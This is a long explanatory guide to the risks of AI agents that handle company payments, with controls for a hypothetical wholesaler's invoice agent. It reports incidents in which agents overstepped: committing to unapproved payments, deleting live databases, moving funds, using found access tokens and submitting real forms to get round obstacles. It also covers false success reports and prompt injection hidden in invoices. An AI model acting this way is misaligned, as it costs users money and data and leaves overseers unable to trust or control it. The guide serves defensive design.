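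A Swedish television production lost the finished edit of a new season of *The Challenge* in October 2026, but the role of AI is disputed. The broadcaster, TV4, postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that, according to sources who spoke to the newspaper Aftonbladet, the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and the agent erased the season. TV4's programme director first denied that an AI agent had acted on its own, which left open whether a person had misused one. The channel then announced that its investigation had found the cause to be "the human factor" and not AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The evidence is too weak to count this as a known agent failure, because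 the sources are anonymous and the investigation is unpublished. TV4 does acknowledge that the backup failed, so Mastiff has to edit the season again from the raw footage.

### Deals that nobody approved

The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a republished New York Times report, describes an agent that agreed to a large payment against its user's original instructions. One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small San Francisco startup, asked the agent to arrange a speech for him at the World Economic Forum in Davos, then went to bed. The agent looked for people connected with the event, texted them and had a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning, it had agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he paid nearly €4,000 just to attend.

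Without the exact wording of the instructions, it is hard to tell whether the agent ignored a clear spending limit or misread a vague one. Either way, it made the commitment through messages alone, so a payment limit might have kept the money from leaving but would not have prevented the commitment.

The invoice agent writes to suppliers, so it could also make promises to them. Suppose a packaging supplier sends ten invoices a month, averaging €1,500 each. It asks for a 4 percent price rise, and the agent agrees by email. Each invoice is now €60 higher, or €7,200 over a year. Once someone updates the order prices to match the email, every payment matches its order, so the usual comparison doesn't reveal the problem. The wholesaler may not legally have to honour the email, but it will at least have to argue about it. The company should therefore watch for any outgoing message that accepts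 a price, a deadline or contract terms.

### Actions beyond the instruction

An agent can also do more inside an account than its owner asked for. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 22 October that major US banks had found outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts, and that some of the agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. These claims come from unnamed sources. Morgan Stanley, one of the banks in the article, said it had not observed any rogue agents on its platforms. Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* notes that the reporting does not establish any financial losses.

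Mills later gave a milder description in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. In many cases, customers had given an agent their username and password, which breaks the bank's terms of service. The agents mostly followed their users' instructions and were not emptying accounts. In the example of unrequested behaviour, an agent phoned a bank to complain without consulting the account holder.

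Part of the confusion comes from the word "unauthorised". A customer can give an agent access to an account against the bank's wishes, and we still wouldn't know whether the customer wanted a particular transfer. Mills' sources said many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity. That makes it hard to rule out misbehaviour, but it also weakens the claim that agents acted on their own, because a customer may have asked the agent to make a strange phone call.

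The banks' response is better documented. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Citigroup bars outside agents from logging in to customer accounts but lets approved services read account data. The brokerage Charles Schwab also blocks unauthorised agents and is developing connections that can read balances but can't move money. If the wholesaler lets its invoice agent log in with a bookkeeper's password, the bank may lock the agent out without warning. Until then, the bank's records will probably show the agent's payments as the bookkeeper's.

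*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a collection of incidents from the security company Cyera, describes a more specific case, although it too rests on one user's report. The user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to close one cryptocurrency trade. The agent wrote and ran code that moved about 1,446 USDT (a digital token meant to be worth one US dollar), nearly the whole available balance, from the user's ordinary wallet to a wallet for futures trading. The money still belonged to the user, but it was now in an account meant for riskier trades. The invoice agent could similarly move the company's tax reserve into the current account so that a batch of payments would go through.

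### Instructions hidden in documents

Unlike the cases so far, prompt injection is an attack on the agent. It lets an outsider use the agent's valid logins against its owner without needing the company's bank password. The invoice agent is especially exposed because its job is to read invoices, and anyone can email it one.

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a related flaw in a chatbot at the researchers' own bank, which could read customer data and trigger actions. An attacker could hide harmful text in a PDF invoice or in the reference line of a bank transfer. If a customer then asked the chatbot to list the month's transactions, the attacker could have gained control of the banking session. The bank quickly fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

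This was cross-site scripting, an older kind of flaw in which a web page runs an outsider's text as code. Programmers have established ways to keep text and code apart on a web page, but no equally dependable way to keep documents and instructions apart in a language model's prompt. Both attacks could arrive in the same PDF files and payment references, which an accounts department has to read.

Prompt injection also differs from an honest mistake because the attacker can keep trying. Suppose the invoice agent ignores 99 percent of hidden instructions, and an attacker sends 100 different ones. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since a text that fails or works once will often do the same again. Still, a 99 percent success rate, which would be excellent for reading scanned invoices, is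 poor protection against an attacker.

An agent that never followed hidden instructions could still believe false information, as Anthropic's shop agents did when they accepted the forged board minutes. A forged document can therefore be dangerous even if it contains no instructions.

### False reports about the work

On the ninth day of testing Replit's coding agent in July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin discovered that it had deleted a live database, even though he had told it to make no more changes without permission. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Lemkin had already complained about the agent's lies and made-up data. He also said an apology email the agent wrote at his request contained falsehoods or half-truths. The published size of the loss, records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, also comes from the agent,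 so it may be inaccurate.

Replit's chief executive called the behaviour unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones. This makes a similar deletion less likely but doesn't make the agent's reports more accurate.

An agent can report a success that didn't happen without intending to deceive anyone. Messages about finished tasks usually describe success, and a model that has learned from many of them may write another one when the task has failed. For example, if the bank's system stops responding while the invoice agent is sending a €1,500 transfer, the agent may still mark the invoice as paid, tell the supplier that the money is on its way, and list the payment in its daily summary. These records agree because the agent wrote them all, and only the bank statement shows that no money left the account. The agent can also make the opposite mistake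 and pay the supplier twice because it assumes that a successful transfer failed.

An agent's explanation of its own behaviour has the same weakness. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the database, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and listed the safety rules it had broken. The model wrote this afterwards in reply to an angry question, much as it would write any other plausible text, though many headlines called it a confession. The Russian news report *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) says Anthropic stresses that a model's explanations can't reliably establish its motives. The answer is still useful as a lead for investigators. It also fits Crane's statement that the agent was working under written rules against destructive actions, which did not prevent the deletion.

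### Which kinds of case are most often reported

The largest collection of such incidents is probably Cyera's. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public records, dated from September 2023 to May 2026, from incident databases, safety research, the security press and online forums. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They ended up with 344 cases relevant to companies, and say that in 188 of them an AI system caused harm without any outside attacker. They sort cases mainly by the harm done:

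| Kind of case | Number | Example in the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 | The PocketOS database |
| Excessive access or bypassed safeguards | 59 | An agent that set up a new cloud project and billing without clear permission |
| Disrupted services or physical systems | 30 | Robotaxis that stopped and stranded passengers |
| Errors that nobody notices at first | 23 | Invented records, or faked test results that hid broken code |
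| Exposed data or secrets | 22 | Secret keys displayed on screen despite a prohibition |
| Financial harm | 19 | Usage bills from agents stuck in loops |

These numbers add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain why. Some individual cases are also doubtful. Three supposedly separate incidents each involved a $47,000 bill from a looping agent, which suggests that one story may have spread in several versions. The collection also describes some of PocketOS's data as permanently lost, although Railway had reported a full recovery. Cyera also has a commercial interest, since it sells security software and advertises a product called Agent Guardian on the page for *Agent-Inflicted Damage*.

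The collection is more useful as a list of things that can go wrong than as a measure of how often they do. Deletions make up 30 percent of the sorted cases, but that isn't the chance that a company's own agent will delete something. Programmers often report problems with coding agents on public websites, while a wholesaler that overpaid a supplier has good reason not to publicize it. Halamish and Tokarev believe that data exposure and excessive access are heavily underreported. They found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp increase from December. The use of agents was growing quickly at the time, but so was public interest in their failures, which may explain part of the increase.

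### How an obstacle leads to a workaround

The PocketOS agent ran into an obstacle, looked for a way around it, and had the access to carry it out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several incidents from tests that follow the same sequence, including cases in which Claude models submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but the cases make the sequence easy to follow.

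Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes a test in which a model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Several times in the same evaluation, the practice form failed to open or closed by accident, and the model went to the real government website and submitted the real form. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 had to work out where a photograph was taken and turned to a local government's property map. Its ability to click through web pages was limited, so it found access tokens in the website's settings file and used them to get the map data directly from the server. The PocketOS agent also used a token it came across while looking for a way to continue.

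Not every failure follows this sequence. Claude Haiku 4.5 faced no obvious obstacle when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during a test that involved random web pages. Anthropic discovered the tip only about two months later. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms.

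Obstacles are common in accounts work. Suppose 5 percent of the wholesaler's invoices have a problem, such as a missing document or a login that doesn't work. The invoice agent then runs into ten obstacles a day. If it stops and asks for help 99 percent of the time, it will still find its own workaround about once every ten working days, or about 25 times a year.

Some workarounds would be harmless, such as searching for a missing order under a different spelling. Others would defeat a control. For example, a payment program may block a €1,500 invoice because it has no goods receipt. The agent could ask the warehouse whether the goods arrived, but if it can write to the warehouse system, it could also create the receipt itself. The payment would then go through, and the order, receipt and invoice would match even though nobody had seen the goods.

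It helps to tell the agent that stopping to report a problem is an acceptable result, because otherwise it may treat every unpaid invoice as a failure. But PocketOS had written rules too, and Anthropic did not rely on instructions alone after its own incidents. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* reports that the company cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could be confident in its safeguards. It also tightened the limits on its web tools and added automatic detection, which blocked all the incidents when Anthropic tested it on them. That is a fairly easy test, because the designers already knew about those incidents. Removing access also stops workarounds that nobody has thought of yet.

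## Limit what the agent can spend, reach and delete

PocketOS had written rules against destructive actions, but its coding agent found a token that could delete live data. If the token had lacked that permission, the hosting company's software would have refused the request, however the agent interpreted the rules. A written instruction is text in the model's prompt, and everything else in the prompt, including emails from suppliers, can also affect what the model does. A bank enforces a payment limit with ordinary software that compares the payment with the limit, so nothing the agent reads or concludes changes the result.

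The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry group of AI developers, recommends enforcing limits on tools and actions outside the agent's reasoning, where text in the prompt can't override them. Written rules are still useful because they reduce how often the agent runs into a limit. An agent that knows about a €5,000 cap can refer a larger invoice to a person straight away. It could also split the invoice into two payments to stay under the cap, so the payment software needs to check for split invoices.

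### List what the agent can reach

The design starts with a list of every system the agent can reach and what it can do there. For the invoice agent, the list might look like this:

| System | Access the job requires | Access to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Reading one invoice mailbox, writing to supplier addresses on file | All other mailboxes |
| Purchase orders | Reading | Creating or changing orders |
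| Goods receipts | Reading | Creating receipts |
| Supplier records | Reading | Changing bank details |
| Ledger | Drafting invoice entries | Changing or deleting posted entries, marking invoices as paid |
| Bank | Requesting a payment | Logging in directly, adding payees, changing limits |

Some access is indirect. Many systems let users reset a password through an emailed link, so an agent that can read the finance manager's mailbox could get into any system that sends reset links there. Passwords and tokens in shared files could also let the agent into other systems. The wholesaler should search every folder and mailbox the agent can read for credentials, and treat whatever those credentials open as part of the agent's reach.

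According to the Frontier Model Forum, an agent is much more likely to leak private data if it has access to such data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Some practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta". One proposed remedy is never to give an agent all three abilities. The invoice agent has all three because it sees the ledger, reads email from anyone and writes to suppliers. It can't work without the ledger and the invoices, so outgoing email is the easiest ability to restrict. If the mail server accepts only supplier addresses from the company's records, it will block the email when a hidden instruction gets the agent to send the ledger to a stranger.

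### Give it its own login and narrow credentials

The agent needs its own login. If it uses the bookkeeper's, the company can't tell which of them made a payment or block the agent without also blocking the bookkeeper. A general service account, like the ones in Guda and colleagues' credit system, is little better because several programs may share it.

The company can restrict which records a credential can access, which operations it permits and how long it works. Limiting where a credential works, as Railway's narrower tokens did, doesn't limit what a program can do there. Expiry mainly protects against credentials that leak or are forgotten in a file. The PocketOS token was long-lived, and one that expired after an hour would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. But expiry does little while a credential is still valid, because an agent can do damage quickly, and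 the deletion took only nine seconds.

A stricter version is to grant a permission only when a task needs it and revoke it immediately afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum lists this among its open research questions and warns that it makes agents less convenient for recurring tasks. Nobody at the wholesaler could grant permissions by hand for 200 invoices a day, but an ordinary program could issue a credential for one invoice when the agent takes it from the queue and cancel the credential when the work is done. The program should use only the queue to decide what access to grant. If it also accepted the agent's justifications for more access, a misled agent could get access beyond the limit.

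### Separate test from live systems and slow down deletion

A test system should have its own accounts, its own credentials and no network route to the live system. Labelling it "test" isn't enough, because an agent that meets an obstacle may look for the real system, as a Claude model did when its practice government form failed to open. The wholesaler's test system should connect to an imitation bank. This separation is easily lost if someone saves time by copying the live settings file, including its passwords, into the test system.

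On the live system, the agent's delete command should only hide a record. A separate program, which the agent can't call, permanently deletes it after a delay. The delay has to be longer than the company takes to notice a missing record. If staff review the supplier records every Friday and the agent deletes some on a Friday evening, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday, five days before the next review. A two-week delay would leave time for a second review in case the first one missed the deletion.

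An agent can also destroy data without deleting anything, for example by overwriting every supplier's address with the same text. The database therefore has to keep earlier versions of each record. Accountants already treat the ledger the same way, correcting a posted entry by adding a new one that reverses it and leaving the original in place.

Backups need a separate account whose credentials the agent never sees, and a retention period that even the company's own administrators can't shorten immediately. They also need to be recent. If the wholesaler copies its ledger every midnight and loses it at the end of a working day, the restored ledger will show that day's 200 invoices as unpaid, although the money has left the bank. If the agent carries on as usual, it may pay them again and pay out another €300,000. Hourly copies would reduce the repeat payments to about 25 invoices, or €37,500.

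### Split each payment into separate jobs

So far the invoice agent has started each payment, approved it and recorded it. In a safer design, the agent only starts the payment, by submitting a request that names the supplier, the invoice and the amount. A payment program, which is ordinary software with its own bank login, looks up the supplier's account number in the company's records, checks the limits and sends the transfer. Another program reads the bank statement and marks the invoice as paid once the money has left the account.

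Under this design, the agent never supplies an account number, so false bank details on a forged invoice can't change where the money goes. The agent also can't record a failed transfer as a payment. A second agent could approve payments instead, but if it ran on the same model, it might miss the same problems as the first, as Seymour Cash did in Anthropic's shop.

The split fails if the agent can change the settings. An agent that can add a supplier or edit an account number can in effect approve its own payments. People should make these changes, and the person who edits bank details shouldn't also be able to release payments.

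### Cap the usage bill

The company can also cap what it pays for the model. Normal work costs the wholesaler about €260 a day, so a daily cap of €500 leaves plenty of room. If the agent gets stuck in a loop at six in the evening and makes a €0.40 call every six seconds, it spends €240 an hour and reaches the cap at seven. Without a cap, the loop would cost €3,360 by eight the next morning.

However, if the daily cap resets at midnight and the loop resumes, the agent uses up the next day's €500 by about 2:05 a.m., and no invoices go through in the morning. A cap of 100 tool calls per invoice works better here because it stops the loop after about ten minutes and at most €40, and the agent can move on to the next invoice. The company still needs the daily cap for faults that slightly affect many invoices. It should also check that the provider's cap stops requests rather than just sending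 a warning email, which may go unread until morning if it arrives at seven in the evening.

### What each payment limit stops

Payment limits differ in which mistakes they stop, so a company usually needs several:

| Limit | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per payment | One very large transfer, such as €150,000 for a €1,500 invoice | Many smaller payments |
| Rate limit | A rapid series of payments | The same payments spread over the day |
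| Daily total | Further losses after the total | Losses up to the total, every day |
| Approved payee list | Payments to unknown accounts | Duplicates and overpayments to real suppliers |
| Low limit for new payees | Large payments to an account that someone has just added | Small payments, and any payment to an established account |
| Single-use card | A second charge to the same card number | A bad first purchase |
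| Signed authorisation | A purchase outside the conditions that a person signed | A poor purchase within them |

A rate limit mainly gives people more time to notice an agent's mistakes. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse with further actions based on it. A slower agent makes fewer payments based on the mistake before someone notices.

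Payee lists should contain account numbers as well as names. When someone changes a supplier's bank details, the payment program should treat the new account as a new payee, even if the wholesaler has used that supplier for ten years.

An agent that buys things online is well suited to single-use cards, which are card numbers that the company creates for one purchase each, often with a maximum amount. ConsumerAffairs, citing a Reuters report, says banks are concerned that shopping agents enter customers' card details directly into websites. If the card is single-use, a dishonest website can't charge it again after the purchase. The wholesaler pays most suppliers by bank transfer, so these cards would help only with occasional purchases.

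### The exposure sum

The invoice agent normally makes 25 payments an hour. Suppose the wholesaler allows 40, to leave room for busy periods, and caps each payment at €5,000. These look like tight limits, but over ten hours they still permit

40 × 10 × €5,000 = €2,000,000,

which is the whole balance. A daily total of €400,000, a third above normal spending, cuts this to €400,000. If the company also limits payments to new payees to €10,000 a day, an attacker who adds a false account can divert at most €10,000 a day to it.

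The total loss also depends on how long the fault lasts. As a rule, exposure is the daily limit times the number of days on which the agent can pay before someone stops it, up to the balance of the account. Suppose a fault starts on Monday morning. If someone finds it that evening, it has had one day. If detection takes two days longer, it has had three:

| Limits in force | Largest loss by Monday evening | Largest loss by Wednesday evening |
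|---|---|---|
| €5,000 per payment, 40 payments an hour | €2,000,000 | €2,000,000 |
| The same, with a €400,000 daily total | €400,000 | €1,200,000 |
| The same, with €10,000 a day for new payees, if the money goes to a new payee | €10,000 | €30,000 |

The total daily payment limit can't be much lower than €400,000, because the wholesaler owes its suppliers about €300,000 a day. Keeping a three-day loss under €400,000 with this limit alone would mean setting it at about €133,000, which would leave more than half the company's invoices unpaid. Faster detection is the only way to reduce this part of the possible loss without blocking normal work. The limit for new payees can be much lower because few legitimate payments go to them.

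These are worst cases, in which every payment is wrong and as large as the limits allow. A more ordinary fault is that the agent pays every invoice twice. It would then attempt 50 payments an hour and reach the rate limit after 48 minutes, having made 20 duplicate payments worth €30,000. If nobody reacts, it continues at 40 payments an hour and reaches the limit on the daily total after six hours and 40 minutes, with about €200,000 in duplicates. The limits therefore give early warning as well as blocking payments, so the company should alert a person whenever the agent reaches one.

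Small details can make a limit much weaker than it looks:

- **The reset time.** At €200,000 an hour, an agent that starts at ten in the evening can spend one day's total before midnight and the next day's by two in the morning. The payment program can prevent this by counting over the last 24 hours or by refusing payments at night.
- **Separate budgets for each payee.** If every new payee had its own €10,000 allowance, 40 invented suppliers would bring the exposure back to €400,000 a day. Dakota, which sells payment software, therefore requires an overall ceiling before a customer can add a payee to an agent's list.
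- **Scheduled payments.** An agent may have arranged transfers that haven't left the account yet. Dakota counts them against the budget for the period in which they fall due, so the agent can't spend the same money again in the meantime.

The wholesaler can also keep less money within the agent's reach. If it moves €400,000 each morning into a separate account for supplier payments, the rest of the €2 million is safe even if the payment program has a bug. This works only if the agent can't start the morning transfer and someone checks the account before refilling it.

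### Signed payment authorisations

In card payments, companies are starting to attach such limits to the authorisation. The best documented scheme is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. According to AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, preventing prompt injection is not currently feasible, so the design treats every agent as a potential attacker.

Before an agent buys something without a person present, the user reviews conditions on a screen that no language model controls and signs them digitally. The signed conditions, called an open mandate, include the agent's cryptographic key, so another program can't use them. The agent then chooses a purchase, gets a signed offer from the merchant and signs a closed mandate for exactly that purchase. The company that holds the user's card details checks the signatures and compares the payment with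 the conditions before releasing a payment credential. The merchant separately checks that the goods match what the user allowed. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code for all these checks, even at companies that use AI agents for other parts of the process. It also recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task.

The conditions in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include a range of amounts, a total budget, allowed payees, execution dates and the number of repeat payments. In one example, the user allows a payment of up to $200 to one merchant within an hour, and the agent spends $199. A budget for several payments is harder to enforce because someone other than the agent has to keep a running total.

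Programmers also need to check the units. AP2 defines amount ranges in cents, but one of its short examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A similar mix-up at the wholesaler could turn a €5,000 cap, stored as 500,000 cents, into a €500,000 cap.

AP2 is weak against an agent that tries to use one open mandate for several purchases. It forbids the agent to sign another purchase until it has a receipt showing that the previous one failed, but it lets payment companies reject overlapping purchases without requiring them to. The rule on the agent gives little protection when the agent is the suspected attacker. A company that uses such a scheme should ask its payment provider whether it rejects overlapping purchases.

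The scheme is also currently of limited use for supplier invoices. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that the first version covers payments that the merchant collects, such as card payments, and that support for real-time bank transfers is planned. The standard may still change. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announces the transfer of AP2 to an industry association that develops open standards, and PYMNTS reports that a working group there will review and develop it alongside a contribution from Mastercard.

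Mastercard and Google developed a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised an agent to do. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) presents it mainly as a protection for shoppers but also mentions agents that manage a company's purchasing. A related service, Agent Pay for Machines, is closer to the wholesaler's needs because organisations can set authorisation rules and spending limits, which Mastercard says software enforces.

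Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026) report in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* that Visa released its framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, companies that let users pay through agents must register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Visa also offers spending controls through its Intelligent Commerce Connect service. In its European programme, Visa ties each transaction to a verified user's explicit instruction, which suits a person making a single purchase better than a company with 200 invoices a day.

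The wholesaler can use the same idea for its bank transfers without waiting for a standard. When a buyer approves a purchase order, the purchasing system can create an authorisation with the supplier's account number, a maximum amount and an expiry date. The payment program then pays only against an authorisation that still has money left on it. If the agent tries to pay a €1,500 invoice twice, the second request fails because the first payment has used up the €1,500. This would block every duplicate payment caused by the fault that pays each invoice twice.

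This protection matters more because the company may not get its money back from the bank. According to the briefing on Mondaq, a payment order can bind a company under US commercial law even if nobody authorised it, provided the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith.

### What the limits cost

Every limit also blocks some legitimate work. If 5 percent of the wholesaler's invoices exceed €5,000, the payment program blocks ten valid payments a day. Someone needs two and a half hours to check them at 15 minutes each. If that person has time for only eight, the queue grows by two a day and reaches 42 after 21 working days. By then, some suppliers will have sent reminders or stopped deliveries.

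The limits can also delay payments on busy days. If 320 invoices totalling €480,000 fall due at the end of a quarter, about 53 of them have to wait until the next day. A late payment may cost the wholesaler an early-payment discount. A new supplier may also have to wait if the wholesaler has already paid €10,000 to other new suppliers that day.

Staff will be tempted to solve these problems by raising the limits, but the effect depends on which limit they raise. If the daily total stays at €400,000, raising the cap per payment from €5,000 to €20,000 does not change the largest possible daily loss, although a single mistake can be four times as large. Raising the daily total to €800,000 doubles the largest possible daily loss. For a predictable peak, the company can raise the total for one day and let the change expire automatically. To choose sensible limits, it can count how many of last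 year's valid payments each limit would have refused.

Narrow permissions cause similar friction. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that restricting an agent's scope can make it less useful. For example, if the invoice agent can't search old email, it may not find the message in which a supplier explained a price difference, and a person has to look for it. If this happens several times a week, it is reasonable to give the agent read-only search of one folder. Full access to the mailbox would also solve the problem, but it would let the agent read password-reset links again.

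Even well-chosen limits can't distinguish a wrong payment from a right one of the same size. Mastercard warns that credentials can be valid "but still misaligned with intent". Suppose the invoice agent pays for goods that never arrived on 1 percent of its invoices. It would make two such payments a day, totaling €3,000, all to approved suppliers and far below every cap. After a month the company would have lost €63,000, and the limits would have blocked none of the payments. To stop these payments, the payment program has to compare each invoice with what the company ordered and what the warehouse received.

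## Check each action automatically before it takes effect

Comparing an invoice with its purchase order and goods receipt is a pre-action check, because it has to happen after the agent requests the payment but before the money leaves the bank. Some pre-action checks are fixed rules about a single tool call or the sequence of several. Others use a language model to judge whether a call looks risky.

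### What a check sees and what it can answer

Before carrying out each tool call, the harness pauses and sends a pre-action check the name of the tool and the details of the request, such as "pay €1,500 to the packaging supplier for invoice 4471". The check can also read the trace and look things up in the company's records.

The wholesaler's check should look for the approval in the purchasing system, which the agent can read but not change, rather than rely on what the agent says. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes software that connects such checks to agents, and points out that a model's claim that somebody approved an action is not evidence of approval.

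A check can allow the call, refuse it, ask a person to decide, or rewrite it. Rewriting needs the most care. If a supplier bills €1,560 for a €1,500 order, the check could lower the payment to €1,500, but the agent might then tell the supplier that it has paid in full. The rewritten call also needs its own check, because it is a different action from the one the agent requested.

The check has to distinguish refused requests from completed payments. Suppose the agent requests a payment at 10:00 and the check refuses it because nobody has approved the invoice. A buyer approves the invoice at 10:30, and the agent tries again at 10:35. The second request should go through. However, if the rule forbids any unapproved request, the 10:00 attempt has already violated the rule and later approval can't undo that. Ferrando notes that such a check will keep refusing valid requests. The rule should cover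 only payments that take effect, while the log keeps the failed attempt for later review.

### Rules on a single call

AgentSpec is a small programming language for rules about what an agent may do. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduce it with a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The rule requires the user's confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member, so the agent can't send the money to a colleague called Bob by mistake. A rule for the invoice agent in the same format could look like this:

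```
rule @stop_unmatched_payment
trigger Pay
check
  !matches_order_and_receipt
enforce
  stop
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here a request to pay. The check is a condition, and the exclamation mark means "not", so the rule stops the payment if the invoice doesn't match. AgentSpec can also ask the user, carry out a different action, or make the model re-examine its plan. Re-examining the plan is the weakest option for payments, because the model would be reviewing its own mistake.

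Most of the work is writing the condition, which a programmer has to do in ordinary code, deciding, for example, how closely the amounts must match. Requiring an exact match would block invoices that differ by a few cents of rounding or a small delivery charge. A 2 percent tolerance would let these through, but it would also let every supplier overcharge by 2 percent, or €6,000 a day on €300,000 of daily payments. A fixed tolerance of €5 per invoice would limit the loss to €1,000 a day across 200 invoices.

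Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. Its rules stopped over 90 percent of unsafe executions by agents that write and run code, in tests covering 25 types of vulnerability. They also eliminated all hazardous actions in simulated household tasks and prevented every violation of traffic law in driving scenarios. Checking the rules took only milliseconds. However, none of these tests involved payments, and the rules covered hazards the team had thought of in advance.

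The team also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. For household agents, about 96 percent of what its rules flagged was hazardous (a precision of 95.56 percent), but they missed 29 percent of the hazards (a recall of 70.96 percent). In driving, its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. A company can use a model to draft rules, but somebody has to look for the missing ones.

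### Rules on the order of events

A rule about a single call can't easily require another step to happen first. τ-bench, which simulates customer service tasks for a retailer and an airline, includes a customer called Sofia Li who wants to return a camera. The agent must confirm her identity before it opens her order. In a test with DynaGuard, a language model that checks another model's output against written policies, the agent opened the order straight away and told her what was in it.

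*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system built to prevent this kind of error. It keeps a trace of every call and its result. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C provisionally adds it to the trace and translates the rules into a logical formula. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of conditions can all hold, then tests whether the longer trace still complies. For Sofia Li's order, the trace must contain an earlier, successful identity lookup that returned the order's owner.

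If the call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate another one and lowers the chance of the same mistake. It can go back to a single wrong word or number when the model's internals are public, but it has to request the whole call again from a commercial model, so rejected calls add to the usage bill.

Agent-C can look up facts that never appeared in the conversation. In another τ-bench task, a customer who paid by credit card insists on a refund to a PayPal account. The company's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the PayPal refund even though its instructions contained this policy. When Agent-C was used, it compared the request with the payment method on record, and the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

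Across the tests, Agent-C raised compliance with the policies from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. For models with public weights, average compliance was about 38 percent with no checks, 74 percent with DynaGuard, 82 percent with AgentSpec and 100 percent with Agent-C. Agent-C's scores are perfect largely because it is designed to refuse any call that breaks its rules. They don't show that a company's written rules cover everything it cares about.

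More surprisingly, the check also raised the share of tasks that the agent completed within the policy, from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5. It seems that steering the model towards a permitted call can help it finish the task. But the effect depends on which check is used. On the retail tasks, the public model Qwen3-32B completed 25.5 percent of tasks without a check, 53.3 percent with Agent-C, and 9.6 percent with DynaGuard.

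### A payment rule written as a formula

Runtime verification means checking a program's behaviour against a formal rule while it runs. Ferrando (2025) argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that it suits language models because they are too opaque and changeable for anyone to prove in advance that they will behave correctly.

The wholesaler could use this rule for its invoice agent: pay an invoice only if the payment program has matched it to a purchase order, a buyer has approved it within the last seven days, and the supplier's bank details have not changed in the last 14 days. As a formula, this is

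□ ∀ i, s, x: pay(i, s, x) → ( ◆ matched(i, x) ∧ ◆[0–7 days] approved(i, x) ∧ ¬ ◆[0–14 days] changed(s) )

Here i is the invoice, s the supplier and x the amount. The square means "always", ∀ means "for every", the arrow means "only if", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The diamond means "at some time up to now", and the brackets limit how far back to look. Because the approval includes the amount, a buyer's approval of €1,500 doesn't cover a payment of €15,000.

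Suppose the payment program matches an invoice on day 1, a buyer approves it on day 2, and the supplier's bank details change on day 3. If the agent requests the payment on day 5, the rule blocks it because the change is only two days old. By day 18 the change no longer blocks the payment, but the approval is 16 days old, so the buyer has to approve the invoice again. The wait gives staff time to confirm the new account with the supplier by phone, but if nobody calls, it only delays any fraud.

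The formula does not stop the agent from paying the same invoice twice. That requires another condition, ¬ ◆ paid(i), where "paid" means that an earlier transfer went through. If "paid" meant only that a transfer had been requested, one failed transfer would block the invoice forever.

Two simultaneous requests from the agent for the same invoice can also defeat the condition, because both checks may find no earlier payment and allow the transfer. One of Ferrando's conditions for reliable prevention is therefore that actions are handled one at a time. The payment program should lock the invoice when the first check begins and release it only when the transfer has succeeded or failed.

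### How much the rules depend on good records

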